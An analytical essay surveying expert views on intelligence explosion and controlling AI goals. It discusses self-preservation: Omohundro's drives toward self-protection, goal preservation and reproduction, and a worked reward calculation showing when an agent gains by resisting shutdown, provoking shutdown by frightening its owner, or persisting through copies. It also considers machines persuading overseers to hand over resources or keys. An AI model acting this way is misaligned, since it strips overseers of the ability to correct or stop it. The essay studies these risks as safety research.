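2. discover simplifying structure that makes hard problems manageable;
3. design new computing devices and algorithms that exploit those discoveries;
4. give the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can go through the same steps themselves.

Philosophers tend to imagine a machine that reasons its way to new knowledge, which Dietterich said works in mathematics and parts of physics. In other fields, he said, knowledge grows almost entirely by testing hypotheses, which is why physicists built the Large Hadron Collider and engineers build prototypes. Experiments also take time, though he didn't say so. A machine that thinks a million times faster than an engineer still has to wait for a factory to make its chips, so if Dietterich is right, Vinge's takeoff within hours is much less likely.

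Simplifying structure is needed because most interesting problems of inference, such as finding the best strategy in a game, are what computer scientists call NP-hard. As far as anyone knows, the time needed to solve such a problem grows exponentially with its size. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. Progress therefore depends on finding some regularity that lets a program skip most of the work. A route planner, for instance, can build long routes out of short ones instead of comparing every route across a country, because any stretch of the shortest route is itself the shortest way between its two ends. In an intelligence explosion, machines would have to keep finding such shortcuts.

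Dietterich thought machines could clearly experiment and design, and that programs had already done some of both. But he knew of no system that had given autonomy and resources to its own creations, and he considered this the only dangerous step. He expected nearly all of these creations to fail, as new devices and programs usually do at first, but he could not rule out an intelligence explosion after enough attempts.

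Dietterich looked for a point at which the process could be stopped. The supply of shortcuts might run out, but few engineers or computer scientists would claim that their research had reached its limits. Governments might regulate research on machines that design algorithms, but such rules would be hard to enforce, and nobody had adopted similar proposals for synthetic biology. The remaining option was to limit the resources a system can give to the systems it designs. Some people worry that a devious system would persuade the people in charge of it to give it more. Dietterich replied that this makes great science fiction, and that engineers limit resources every day when they test new devices.

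But engineers test a device so that they can use it, and after the tests they lift the limits. People can also carry out the dangerous step themselves. In a laboratory, for example, a program could design a better program, and a committee could inspect the design, approve it and run it on a larger computer, where it would design the next one. No machine would have granted autonomy to anything, but each generation would be more capable than the last, and Good's argument requires only that. The committee's power to slow or stop the series would be an important safeguard, but only if its members understood what they were approving.

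Dietterich's rule was that we must not grant autonomy to systems that we don't understand and can't control. On a strict reading, people had already broken it. In an essay that MIRI excerpted, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan wrote that existing programs help to drive cars, fly aeroplanes and approve loans, although at some deep level we don't really understand how they produce their behaviour.

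Joshua Bongard, a roboticist at the University of Vermont, expected someone to create a self-improving machine on purpose. He imagined commanding a machine to "survive, reproduce, and improve the best way possible", and thought researchers would sooner or later discover how to build one. He thought it would teach us a great deal about the ways in which things can think, but would probably leave us very little time to learn. Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin, who study human behaviour, assumed that machines would one day control their own electricity and bandwidth, and asked whether such machines would develop a sense of self.

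The psychologist Susan Blackmore doubted that anyone needed to design the process. She argued that memes (ideas and habits that spread by copying) took over human brains and redesigned them, and that a new replicator is doing the same to our digital machinery. If she is right, Dietterich was wrong that an explosion can't happen by accident. But a silly video may spread much better than a clever program, so Blackmore would need a reason to think that selection for what gets copied most favours intelligence.

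### Is intelligence one thing?

Peter Norvig (2015), Google's director of research and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, rejected Good's argument in *Ask Not Can Machines Think*. He quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and complained that the passage "fetishizes" intelligence as "a monolithic superpower". The smartest person isn't always the most successful, he wrote. He had recently spent an hour reading the news about the Middle East and thinking, without coming up with a solution, and he was pretty sure that a machine that thought as well as any human but a thousand times faster wouldn't have found one either. He added that computational complexity theory describes a wide class of problems that nobody will ever have enough computing power to solve, however clever they are.

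Norvig was right about all of this, but it does little to weaken Good's argument. In an hour, the faster machine would do a thousand hours of thinking, or about six weeks without a break, which isn't long to work on peace in the Middle East. Peace there also depends on what millions of people will accept, so it is a poor guide to engineering problems, and Good's argument is only about designing machines. The premise that makes this clear comes just before the passage Norvig quoted, and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* includes it. Norvig's objection would succeed if designing machines were a problem that resists intelligence, but it can't resist intelligence completely, since people keep getting better at it.

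The complexity argument also applies to human engineers, who can't solve large NP-hard problems exactly and settle for approximate answers. A machine might find better approximations. Norvig showed that intelligence has limits, but not that they are near the human level. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of the fear of superintelligence, illustrated this point with an analogy in *Superintelligence*, a talk on his website Idle Words. Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution could only produce one by first producing human beings. There may likewise be minds far more intelligent than ours that evolution on Earth could not reach.

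The same mathematics suggests a better objection, which Norvig didn't make. Suppose that each improvement takes twice as much thinking to find as the one before. A machine a thousand times faster than its designers would then find only about ten more improvements than they could in the same time. If those ten made the next machine only slightly faster, progress would soon become very slow. Nobody knows whether improvements in AI get harder at that rate, but if they do, there will be no explosion unless machines find shortcuts quickly enough to compensate.

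Chris Anderson, who runs the TED conferences, wrote in his Edge essay that intelligence doesn't reach its full power in small units, and that a society can be smarter than any person in it. This gives some support to Norvig's suspicion that a single fast thinker would achieve little, though machines could also work together.

Tomaso Poggio (2015), whose vision systems at MIT had impressed Koch and Tononi, used neuroscience to argue in *"Turing+" Questions* that intelligence is not a single thing. He asked readers to imagine showing a machine a picture and asking it questions such as what is there, who is there, and what this girl is thinking about this boy. Answering them takes different abilities, which often correspond to separate parts of the brain. Even recognising objects and recognising faces involve rather distinct parts of the visual cortex. Popular science journals once wrote about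 "the problem of life" as if it had one solution, but biology turned out to contain many problems. Poggio expected the same of intelligence. He concluded that there is little reason to fear the sudden appearance of a superhuman machine.

The online essay describes these problems as "rather independent", while the book version, which MIRI excerpted, calls them "independent". If they were fully independent, progress on one would never help with another. But deep learning had just made great progress on both speech and images with the same general method. Engineers don't necessarily need two inventions for two tasks that a brain handles in different places.

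Separate abilities can also produce sudden results when they are combined. If designing machines requires five abilities and engineers have built four, adding the fifth may change a great deal at once. Poggio seems to have seen this, because he wanted an independent international organisation to monitor the "supralinear risk" of combining such technologies, a risk greater than the sum of the separate risks. He also wrote that almost any progress in research on intelligence will lead to advances in all the other great problems of science and technology. If those problems include building better AI, Poggio accepted much of the feedback that Good's argument depends on.

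### What the machines of 2014 could do

Rodney Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, argued that people were badly overestimating current machines. A person who can label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy can also see where the baby is and how to pick it up. When a program produces the same label, we tend to credit it with the person's general competence, although it has performed only one task.

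Brooks explained that the labelling program can assign each pixel a probability of belonging to a baby, but it has no model of how a baby's parts fit together, so it might label a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby. Its output is also useless for working out where a robot should hold the bottle. Chess programs beat every human player, but the only reason they can give for a move is that it leaves the opponent with worse options, so people can learn from them only by playing against them. Brooks compared people who expect runaway AI from such programs to people who see a more efficient car engine and expect a warp drive.

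This is a good warning to anyone who sees an impressive demonstration and expects a human-level machine soon. But chess is an awkward example for Brooks, because a machine can outdo everyone at it without any wider competence, and designing learning algorithms might be a similar task. Dietterich's requirement that the machine carry out experiments suggests that it needs some grasp of the world, but he didn't say how much.

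Brooks was also surer of his conclusion than his reasons allowed. He admitted that we have no idea how long it will take to give deep learning a sense of spatial structure, or whether the approach will reach a dead end. Given that uncertainty, nobody can be confident that the next advance is decades away. He also recalled that many researchers had wrongly been sure there was no future in backpropagation, the thirty-year-old method from which deep learning developed.

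In MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), Bensinger had replied on 8 January to Brooks's earlier blog post, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. He thought the post did an excellent job of dispelling myths about current AI, but complained that people were reacting to whatever the word "AI" brought to mind, such as an evil robot army or a day job testing image software, rather than to what Bostrom had claimed. The same complaint applies to Brooks's Edge essay. In *A Difficult Topic*, Nick Bostrom (2015) wrote that machines are currently very bad at thinking except in certain narrow domains. Bostrom and Brooks agreed about the machines of 2014 but not about what might follow them.

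Several other contributors said mainly that machines would not match people soon:

- Gary Marcus (2015), in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, noted that a program which had learned to detect a cat from 10 million video frames was a long way from understanding what a cat is, but he saw no barrier in principle.
- Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, denied in their Edge essay that human-level AI was just around the corner, and thought the remaining problems would take a generation of talented researchers.
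- The writer Nicholas Carr, who posted his answer on his blog, Rough Type (2015), said that thinking machines weren't about to leap beyond us and would go on doing the bidding of their programmers.
- The physicist Freeman Dyson did not expect thinking machines in the foreseeable future. He added that if he was wrong, as he often was, any thoughts he had on the question were irrelevant.

These are opinions about when machines will reach the human level, and someone could accept all of them and still expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, had separated the question of when human-level AI will arrive from whether an explosion will follow, as Chalmers did. They claimed a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance of an explosion if it arrives. Sceptics mostly argued about the date. Muehlhauser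 (2015) listed published replies to them in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, and noted that his answers to the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni and the economist Alex Tabarrok covered timelines.

Bart Kosko (2015), an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, claimed in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers* that the real advance had come from hardware. He discussed the most popular machine-learning algorithms, including *k*-means clustering, which sorts data into groups of similar items and dates from the 1960s or earlier, and backpropagation, which got its name in the 1980s but is at least a decade older. Kosko argued that both are special cases of one standard statistical method, which works like a climber who keeps going uphill and almost always ends on the nearest hilltop, whether or not it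 is the highest. Faster computers let the method handle larger problems. Since the programs consist mainly of additions and multiplications, Kosko thought they were unlikely to wake up and take over the world.

Other contributors explained the same progress differently. Brooks said that deep learning depended on huge data sets and powerful computers but also, crucially, on new scientific ideas. The computer scientist Marti Hearst was closer to Kosko. In an essay MIRI excerpted, she attributed the improvement in speech recognition largely to data, storage and fast networks. Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, credited cheap computer power and plentiful training data. Even if Kosko was right that the central methods were old, that would not show that self-improvement is unlikely. If old algorithms become more capable whenever computers get faster, a machine could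 produce further progress just by helping to design faster computers, with no new theory of intelligence. That would make Solomonoff's speed argument easier to defend, at least until hardware reaches its physical limits.

Kosko's hill-climber suggests a more serious obstacle, though he didn't apply it to self-improvement. A system that improves itself only by small changes may reach a design that no small change can improve, and stop there. Evolution faces a similar difficulty, which is why it never turned a cheetah into a motorcycle. But it did eventually produce engineers, who could plan a design that no series of small changes would have reached. A self-improving machine might get past this obstacle in a similar way if it could reason about designs instead of finding each one by trial and error.

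Neil Gershenfeld (2015), in *Yes, But*, expected progress to level off. He wrote that disruptive technologies grow exponentially at first, so hardly anyone notices them until the numbers are large and there seems to be a revolution. Around that time, growth usually runs into limits and the exponential becomes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The extreme hopes and fears then disappear. He thought AI was going through this in 2015.

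But the early part of such a curve is almost no help in predicting where it will level off. For example, two sigmoids could both start at 1 and at first double every year, but have ceilings of a thousand and a million. After five years they would be at about 31 and 32. After fifteen years, the first would have nearly levelled off at 970, while the second would have passed 31,000 and still be climbing. Gershenfeld gave no measurements showing which kind of curve AI was on, or that it was close to the bend.

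Muehlhauser had already answered a similar objection in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), a response to *The Myth Of AI*, an Edge discussion led by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that included Brooks and Gershenfeld. Muehlhauser wrote that he and his colleagues did not think AI progress was exponential. His answer is fair but incomplete. Good's argument concerns what happens once machines do the designing, and it doesn't rely on extrapolating past progress. But Gershenfeld's point about limits would still apply after that, since a machine's improvements to its successors could also level off.

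### Dennett's more pressing danger

In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that the Singularity resembled an urban legend because it had some scientific plausibility and a punch line that makes people shudder. This may explain why the idea spreads, but many true stories are also plausible and frightening. Dennett did not argue that machines could not improve themselves, and his main purpose was to draw attention to a danger he thought was much closer.

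Dennett feared that people would hand over control to machines that can't think. He argued that each step makes sense by itself. We would be foolish to do long sums on paper when we have a calculator, or to ignore satellite navigation. If a program such as IBM's Watson becomes better than any doctor at diagnosis, a doctor who overrules it will risk a malpractice suit. Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as we keep up our own skills and don't imagine that the machines understand more than they do. But he thought people always credit such programs with too much understanding, and so would trust them with tasks beyond their competence. Another contributor, who thought we were very far from any Singularity, worried that many small bugs in interconnected systems might add up to a catastrophic failure.

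Dennett's priorities were reasonable in 2015, because the machines he described already existed. But the two dangers are connected. People might let a program design its successor because it has been right more often than they have, just as a doctor defers to Watson. By handing over one sensible task at a time, a laboratory could take the step that Dietterich wanted to prevent, even if nobody there believed in the Singularity.

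### The case that self-improvement will come

The contributors who expected machines to improve themselves wrote no more than the sceptics, and several of them stated their conclusions without giving reasons. Bostrom wrote that we have little information about when superintelligence will arrive, and should spread our estimates over a wide range of dates. He also thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would most likely be quicker than the step from current AI to the human level. He would still be right if human-level AI took eighty years to arrive and superintelligence took another seventy. He didn't explain in his Edge essay why he expected the later step to be quicker.

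Joscha Bach (2015), a cognitive scientist at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard, gave more of an argument in *The Age Of The New Machines*. He pointed out that technology scales in a way that living things don't. The speed of the fastest bird didn't limit the speed of aeroplanes, and he expected artificial minds to outdo human ones in the same way. He thought they would replace engineers, scientists and eventually AI programmers, and could then become "self-perfecting". Like Cegłowski's cheetah, the comparison with birds is a good reason not to treat the human brain as a ceiling, but it doesn't show how hard it is to surpass it.

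Bach did not think the change would happen in an instant. He expected many kinds of specialised AI to come first, and thought people could adapt to them. This is a good reason to expect gradual progress until machines replace AI programmers, but it doesn't show that progress would stay gradual once machines did the research. He also predicted that once generally intelligent machines became feasible, they would be relatively cheap, and every government and large corporation would have to use them or face extinction. That is a problem for Dietterich's plan, because an organisation that limits its machines' resources might lose to one that doesn't.

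In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Daniel Hillis (2015), a computer scientist who co-founded the company Applied Invention, wrote that the machines we make will be smarter than we are, and the machines they make will be smarter still. He thought it was in the nature of intelligence to grow. He compared thinking machines to corporations and governments, which people designed to serve them but which developed their own goals and grew beyond our ability to fully understand or control. He therefore wanted designers to build human values into the machines, a problem that Omohundro, Russell and Yudkowsky also addressed.

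Hillis's comparison with companies supports his worry about control better than his claim about growth. A large company can do things that no individual could, including designing computers, and companies often create other companies. Yet they have existed for centuries without producing a runaway series of ever more intelligent organisations. Hillis could reply that companies are made of people, whose brains they can't redesign, while a machine could change every part of itself. That may well be the important difference, but it means that greater-than-human ability isn't enough to start an intelligence explosion, because the system must also be able to improve the source of that ability.

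In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, Jaan Tallinn (2015) made the most modest claim. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had co-founded two organisations that study catastrophic risks, called AI a "meta-technology", meaning one that can develop further technologies, either with people or perhaps on its own. A program that only helps engineers already fits this description, so it doesn't depend on machines having the broad competence that Brooks found lacking. If such programs help people build better AI, there is some feedback, though it might be too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

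Tallinn wanted researchers to study the danger in advance, as Manhattan Project scientists had done. In their report LA-602, they examined whether a nuclear detonation could set off a runaway reaction and burn up the atmosphere. They could do so because they knew enough physics to compare the energy such a reaction would release with the energy it would lose. The corresponding calculation for self-improving machines would weigh how much each improvement adds to a machine's design ability against how much harder the next improvement is to find, but neither Tallinn nor the sceptics had figures for either.

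## What did the contributors say about giving machines goals that people can control?

Good had said that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Spectrum's contributors said very little in 2008 about how to meet that condition. Zorpette's introduction mentioned the danger in one sentence, about people becoming the prey of "synthetic savants". Eric Hahn said he wasn't worried about *The Matrix* but hoped the new intelligence wouldn't run Windows.

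In *The Singularity*, Brooks argues that machines won't take over from us because he expects people and machines to merge, so there will be no "us" to take over from. He says we will "always be a step ahead" of our machines because we will put the technologies we use to build them into our own heads and bodies.

This doesn't follow even if Brooks is right about the implants. A person who adopts a machine's technology can at best match the machine, and some of that technology, such as a program that needs a building full of computers, won't fit in a head. Chess is a discouraging precedent. In an Edge essay that MIRI excerpted, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski pointed out that players have used chess programs to improve since Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and that the standard of human play has risen. But they still lose to the programs, as Brooks himself noted in 2015.

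Two of Edge's contributors described gentler versions of the merger. The software artist Scott Draves wrote that when complex cells, many-celled bodies and brains first appeared, the older system remained and the new one worked with it. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly suggested that people might live inside a global AI as microbes live inside us. Both comparisons suggest that people would survive, but not that they would control the AI. The bacteria that became part of complex cells can no longer live alone, and gut microbes can't stop their host from taking an antibiotic that may kill them.

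Hanson's emulations would avoid part of the problem, though he discussed them in terms of economics. A scanned brain already has a person's values, so nobody has to write them down. Chalmers made this point too, according to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of his paper on the website GreaterWrong. But the scan would also copy the person's ambition and fear of death.

The speed of the change also matters. Vinge's notes for a talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), define a soft takeoff as one in which the whole transition takes years, perhaps with no agreement about when it began or ended. That would leave time to notice and correct a badly chosen goal, whereas the hard takeoff in his Spectrum essay takes hours. In their Edge essay, DeepMind's founders similarly thought that the generation of work still ahead would give researchers time to address "the many subtle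 safety and ethical questions". The extra time would help only if people used it and could still change the goal after finding the mistake.

### How a goal can be wrong

By 2015, several computer scientists who contributed to Edge saw control as a problem of specifying goals. This view relies on the rational agent model, which Omohundro traced to microeconomics work by von Neumann and others in the 1940s. He described the model in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), a set of talk slides from Self-Aware Systems.

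The agent has a utility function, U, which gives a score to every possible series of sensations S₁, …, S_N. It also has a probability function, P, which estimates how likely each series is if the agent takes the actions A₁, …, A_N. At every step it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all the possible series, of

U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A₁, …, A_N).

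The agent then updates its model based on what happens and chooses again. No computer can do this exactly, because the number of steps grows as N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ, where S and A are now the numbers of possible sensations and actions. With ten of each, an agent looking twenty moves ahead would need about 2 × 10⁴¹ steps. Omohundro therefore regards real AI systems as approximations of this ideal agent.

This procedure doesn't check whether the utility function U is any good. In his essay for Edge, Stuart Russell complained that AI researchers, like statisticians and economists, take the utility function as given. If a machine behaves badly, they say its decisions were great but its utility function was wrong, which isn't the machine's fault. Russell questioned this excuse. He said people would blame him if he behaved that way, because we expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as what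 is true.

Suppose a household robot scores a point for every minute it saves in getting dinner ready, and its goal leaves out the vase on the sideboard. It will break the vase if that saves a second. A clumsy robot can do only limited damage this way, but a more capable one will find more shortcuts, including some its designers never thought to forbid. Russell later wrote, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, that the real problem is that AI may become incredibly good at achieving something other than what we want. He called the Hollywood idea of machines turning spontaneously evil silly.

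In 2015 he thought that such a mismatch might even end the human species if the machines were more capable than people. He also saw a more immediate need for research on value alignment, because domestic robots and self-driving cars will need to share a good deal of our value system. That reason doesn't depend on Good's argument, so someone who expects no intelligence explosion can accept it.

But people's choices conflict, which is a problem for a machine that learns values from them. Yudkowsky used a standard example in a later talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90 percent chance of $5 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the utility of $1 million must be more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million. When both chances are halved, to 50 percent for $1 million and 45 percent for $5 million, many people switch to the larger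 prize, although halving both sides of an inequality can't reverse it. No utility function fits both choices, so a machine that learned from them would have to treat one as a mistake.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, argued that an agent's utility function contains information that isn't in its beliefs. He based this on David Hume's distinction between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. He imagined two futures a hundred million years away. In one, an intergalactic civilisation is full of strange and diverse minds, most of them happy most of the time. In the other, something has turned most of the available matter into paperclips. If one mind prefers the first future, we can trace that preference to a ">" in its program. We can also imagine a second mind with a "<" in the same place, which would prefer the paperclips even if it learned more facts.

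He concluded that we may need to build the first sufficiently advanced AI with a utility function whose maximum "pinpoints" the good future. This very demanding standard is reasonable if the machine's first goal can't be changed later, but people who can correct the machine don't need to get everything right at the start.

Yudkowsky added that his concern about superintelligence did not mean he expected it soon, so contributors who argued only that human-level AI was far away were not disagreeing with him. He compared himself to the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly robbed banks because that was where the money was. He thought the most important questions were about more powerful minds because they have bigger effects.

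### Intelligence without ambition

In Spectrum, Pinker had dismissed the Singularity. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accepted that a machine can reason. He praised Thomas Hobbes's idea that reasoning is a kind of reckoning, and thought Turing and the early models of neural networks had vindicated it. But he denied that a reasoning machine would want to take over. He saw intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, and thought the goal had to come from somewhere else. He argued that some people crave power because natural selection shaped them that way, and that engineers don't have to build that craving into machines.

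Joscha Bach made the same argument in the excerpt MIRI published. He called intelligence a toolbox for reaching a given goal, and attributed our desires for self-preservation and power to primate evolution. Roger Schank, a veteran AI researcher, thought nobody should be frightened of anything we can produce. He said that if we could build a machine that walked and talked, we would first use it as a household robot. It wouldn't form a union with other robots, he argued, because we would have no reason to build that ability into a servant, and computers don't have human needs.

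Pinker and Yudkowsky agree that intelligence doesn't determine a machine's goals. Pinker concluded that we have no reason to expect an intelligent machine to want power, and Yudkowsky concluded that we have no reason to expect it to want what is good for us. Both conclusions follow from the shared premise. They disagree about how hard it is for engineers to build in harmless goals, since Pinker's argument depends on this being fairly easy and Yudkowsky's depends on it being hard.

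Omohundro's argument is a more direct challenge to Pinker because it starts with a goal that looks harmless. On the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, he wrote that a machine with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on, because it would play none if somebody turned it off. The slides list self-protection, preservation of the goal, reproduction and the acquisition of resources among what he called "rational drives". These drives are instrumental, because each serves whatever final goal the machine has. In his Edge essay he added that most systems will probably pursue them in harmful ways unless designers carefully build in human values.

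A machine can have a reason to stay on even if nobody gives it the instincts of a primate. Schank's servant may have no fear of death, but if its only goal is to serve dinner at seven, being switched off at six would make it fail.

The security expert Bruce Schneier overlooked this when he wrote that threatening to execute a machine would have no meaningful effect unless somebody had deliberately programmed it to preserve itself. He worried more that our legal system relies on punishment to deter crime, and he couldn't see what it would mean to fine a machine. If Omohundro is right, a fine might work well, because money helps with most goals. But the machine would also have a reason to hide its crimes and to stop anyone from collecting the fine.

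Bongard thought the danger would correspond exactly to the leeway we give machines in how they fulfill our goals. He contrasted a machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt with one told to survive, reproduce and improve. But both instructions end with "the best way possible", which leaves the method completely open. Omohundro would say that the first machine may also try to survive, since it can't pull widgets otherwise. To limit its leeway, someone would have to give it a modest task and also restrict what it may do.

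Machines might also acquire such motives in a way closer to how we did. Tracy and Laurin argued in Edge that if machines controlled their own resources, the ones that survived would have at least one goal concerning themselves, which is to become more efficient or productive. Competition among the machines would select for that goal, even though machines have no primate ancestors. The argument depends heavily on machines controlling their own resources, since people who kept control of the electricity could choose which machines survived.

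Omohundro's argument also has a limit, because the drives appear only in systems that plan, and only if the planning covers their own future. His slides help to show this by ranking designs from a machine that always does the same thing, through stimulus and response, simple learning and deliberation, to self-improving and finally fully rational systems. A program that labels photographs doesn't consider what would happen if somebody turned it off, so it has no reason to prevent that. Pinker was right about the machines of 2014, but a machine that people could trust with a long and complicated job would have to plan.

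### What it would take to accept shutdown

Suppose an agent earns 10 units for every step it runs, and somebody asks it to shut down. If it accepts, it earns nothing more. If it tries to avoid shutdown, it loses 15 units for trying and may fail. With ten steps left and a chance *p* of success, avoiding shutdown is worth 100*p* − 15 units on average.

| Steps left | Accept | Avoid, with an even chance of success | Chance of success above which avoiding pays |
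|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10 | never pays |
| 10 | 0 | 35 | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 485 | 1.5% |

The units could be games of chess or doses of vaccine. With ten steps left, the agent does better to resist whenever its chance of success is above 15 percent, even though it has no fear or desire to dominate anyone and its goal doesn't mention survival. With a hundred steps left, a 2 percent chance is enough. An agent that looks only one step ahead always accepts, so designers could make machines obedient by making them short-sighted, but such machines would be of little use for long jobs.

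Another version of the goal gives the agent a bonus for accepting shutdown. With ten steps left and an even chance of escape, a bonus of 30 is too small, because avoiding shutdown is still worth 35. A bonus of 150 is too large, because the agent would earn only 100 by finishing its work. It would accept shutdown at once, but it would also gain by getting somebody to request it, which it might do by frightening its owner.

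Suppose the designers set the bonus at 100, which is what the remaining work is worth. The agent accepts shutdown, because avoiding it can bring at most 85 even if the attempt is certain to succeed. It also gains nothing by provoking a shutdown request. But it has no reason to look after the off switch. If the switch breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's total by 1, the agent ends up with 99 if it repairs the switch and 100 if it doesn't. The designers would also have to reward the repair and anything else that keeps people in control.

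They would also have to define shutting down. If an agent's goal counts work done by its copies, it could accept shutdown, collect its 100 units and earn another 100 through a copy left running elsewhere. This is Omohundro's drive to reproduce. The drive to preserve a goal follows from the original sums in the table, because switching the agent from chess to draughts would reduce its future chess to zero, just as turning it off would. A machine given a mistaken goal therefore has a reason to resist correction, unless the goal allows for correction.

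Russell later proposed an approach that doesn't need a bonus. Aventine, introducing an interview with him, summarised it as programming a fundamental uncertainty into machines, including uncertainty about what people want. For example, a machine might estimate a 60 percent chance that finishing its task would do people 100 units of good and a 40 percent chance that it would do 100 units of harm. If it carries on, the expected benefit is 60 − 40, or 20. If it lets a person decide, and that person always knows which case is true, the expected benefit is 60, because the person stops it when the task would do harm. The machine accepts shutdown because it learns something about its own goal from the request.

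But people make mistakes. If the person is wrong with probability *e*, letting them decide is worth 60 − 100*e*, which is better than the 20 from carrying on as long as they are wrong less than 40 percent of the time. If the machine becomes 99 percent sure that its task is good, carrying on is worth 98 and deferring is worth 99 − 100*e*, so it should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. The machine therefore becomes less likely to accept correction as it becomes more certain, which is a serious problem if it is wrong.

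Omohundro also wanted protection outside the machine. He rejected some people's fear that intelligent systems will be impossible to control, arguing that they must obey the laws of physics and mathematics. Citing Seth Lloyd's analysis of the universe's computing power, he concluded that the whole universe, working as a quantum computer since the big bang, could not have found a hard 500-bit cryptographic key. But a machine doesn't need to guess the key if it can find a fault in the surrounding software or persuade somebody to hand the key over. Omohundro knew that current systems were nowhere near good enough, and called for software that mathematicians could prove correct and secure. Such software would deal with the faults but wouldn't stop a machine from persuading somebody to give it the key.

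He also compared machines to early humans, who he said survived by limiting their individual drives and cooperating. Moral emotions do this from inside, and political, legal and economic institutions do it from outside, so he wanted both for machines. This seems sensible, since either might work where the other fails, though a legal system works best when no one it governs can overpower it.

People might also leave a machine on because they feel sorry for it. In 2008 Brooks said that one of his dreams was to build a robot that people would feel bad about switching off, as if they were ending a life. Murray Shanahan, who works on cognitive robotics, asked in 2015 whether a human-level AI would suffer if we blocked every attempt it made to reach its goals. He suspected that we wouldn't find out how to answer until we met such an AI. If it would suffer, controlling it does a moral harm that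 the calculations above leave out.

### Machines that find good values themselves

Dirk Helbing, who studies complex social systems, thought it might be bad if people chose the ethics of machines. In the passage MIRI excerpted, he argued that machines that followed our principles of self-interest could not overcome crime, conflict and war, and that it might be better to let them evolve their own, superior ethics. He expected them to learn that cooperation works and that diversity is good for innovation.

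Helbing may be right that cooperation is usually beneficial, but that depends on others being able to help or hurt you, and a machine far more capable than people might need very little from us. He also called the machines' ethics "superior" without saying by what standard. If he meant our standard, we already have the values he wanted the machines to discover, and if he meant theirs, the ethics of Yudkowsky's paperclip-maker could count as superior too.

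Chalmers's argument mostly assumes, with Hume, that values are independent of intelligence. If Immanuel Kant was right instead, a more rational machine will have better values, which would support Helbing's view, although people will be less able to constrain its values. Omohundro rejected the idea that intelligent systems will automatically be ethical, because goals in a rational system are completely separable from reasoning. That is true of the model he used, but a follower of Kant would deny that the model captures everything about being rational. Even so, it would be unwise to build a machine whose safety depends on Kant being right. Maria Popova, a writer, thought that moral machines were possible but warned that "their ideals will not be our ideals".

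Alexander Wissner-Gross was optimistic because he thought intelligent machines would try to improve their futures by making themselves freer. He considered destructive acts highly unintelligent because they tend to be hard to reverse and so reduce future freedom of action. He also thought machines that understood our feelings would be better at working with us.

But Wissner-Gross's premise is very close to Omohundro's. Money and computing power increase a machine's future options, and shutdown removes nearly all of them. A machine seeking its own freedom would therefore have a strong reason to resist shutdown, and it could destroy something that mattered only to us without losing much freedom. Wissner-Gross seems to have seen the risk, because he suggested that, for safety, we consider designing machines to maximise humanity's future freedom instead of their own. That would be safer, but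 designers would again have to specify a goal, including whose freedom counts when two people want incompatible things and whether the machine may stop people from making choices they can't undo, such as having children.

He also argued that even machines that care only about their own freedom have a reason to treat us well. By doing so, they can rationally raise their estimate of the chance that they live in a universe where still higher intelligences treat them well. He compared this with what many supporters of animal rights have already realised. The comparison is not very reassuring, because people treat most farm animals badly. The reasoning is also odd, because a machine's kindness to us would not cause anything more intelligent to be kind to it, and would at most be evidence about how intelligent beings behave.

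### Whose goals?

Several contributors saw the machines' owners as the main danger. Bach expected the motives of artificial minds to be, at least initially, those of the organisations and individuals who use them. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, titled the book version of his essay "He Who Pays the AI Calls the Tune". He cited Michael Kosinski's finding that it takes only four Facebook "likes", on average, to tell whether someone is straight or gay. Anderson wrote that gay men could once choose whether to announce their sexuality, for example by wearing a T-shirt, but that people now have no idea what they are revealing.

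A system that does this carries out its owner's wishes and harms the person it exposes, without having a faulty goal or a wish to survive. Kai Krause, a software designer, found the idea of one large machine overtaking us laughable, and worried more about the drug companies, insurers and armed forces that already license AI. Better methods for making machines follow instructions would not help with these problems and might make them worse.

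Alex Pentland of MIT thought a global AI already existed, with credit cards and mobile phones as its eyes and ears. He saw the danger in concentrated power and wanted everyone to have equal control and access. But he also wanted to replace most of today's bureaucracies with digital systems that gather accurate information and ensure that resources are distributed according to a plan. Somebody would have to write that plan, and whoever could change it would have the kind of power that worried him.

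Hillis compared thinking machines with governments and companies. Over time, he wrote, an organisation's goals are "never exactly aligned with the intentions of the designers". On this view, a machine's owner is in the same position as a company's founders. Anderson fears that the machine will obey its owner, while Hillis fears that it will eventually stop doing so. Both could be right about different machines, or about the same machine at different times.

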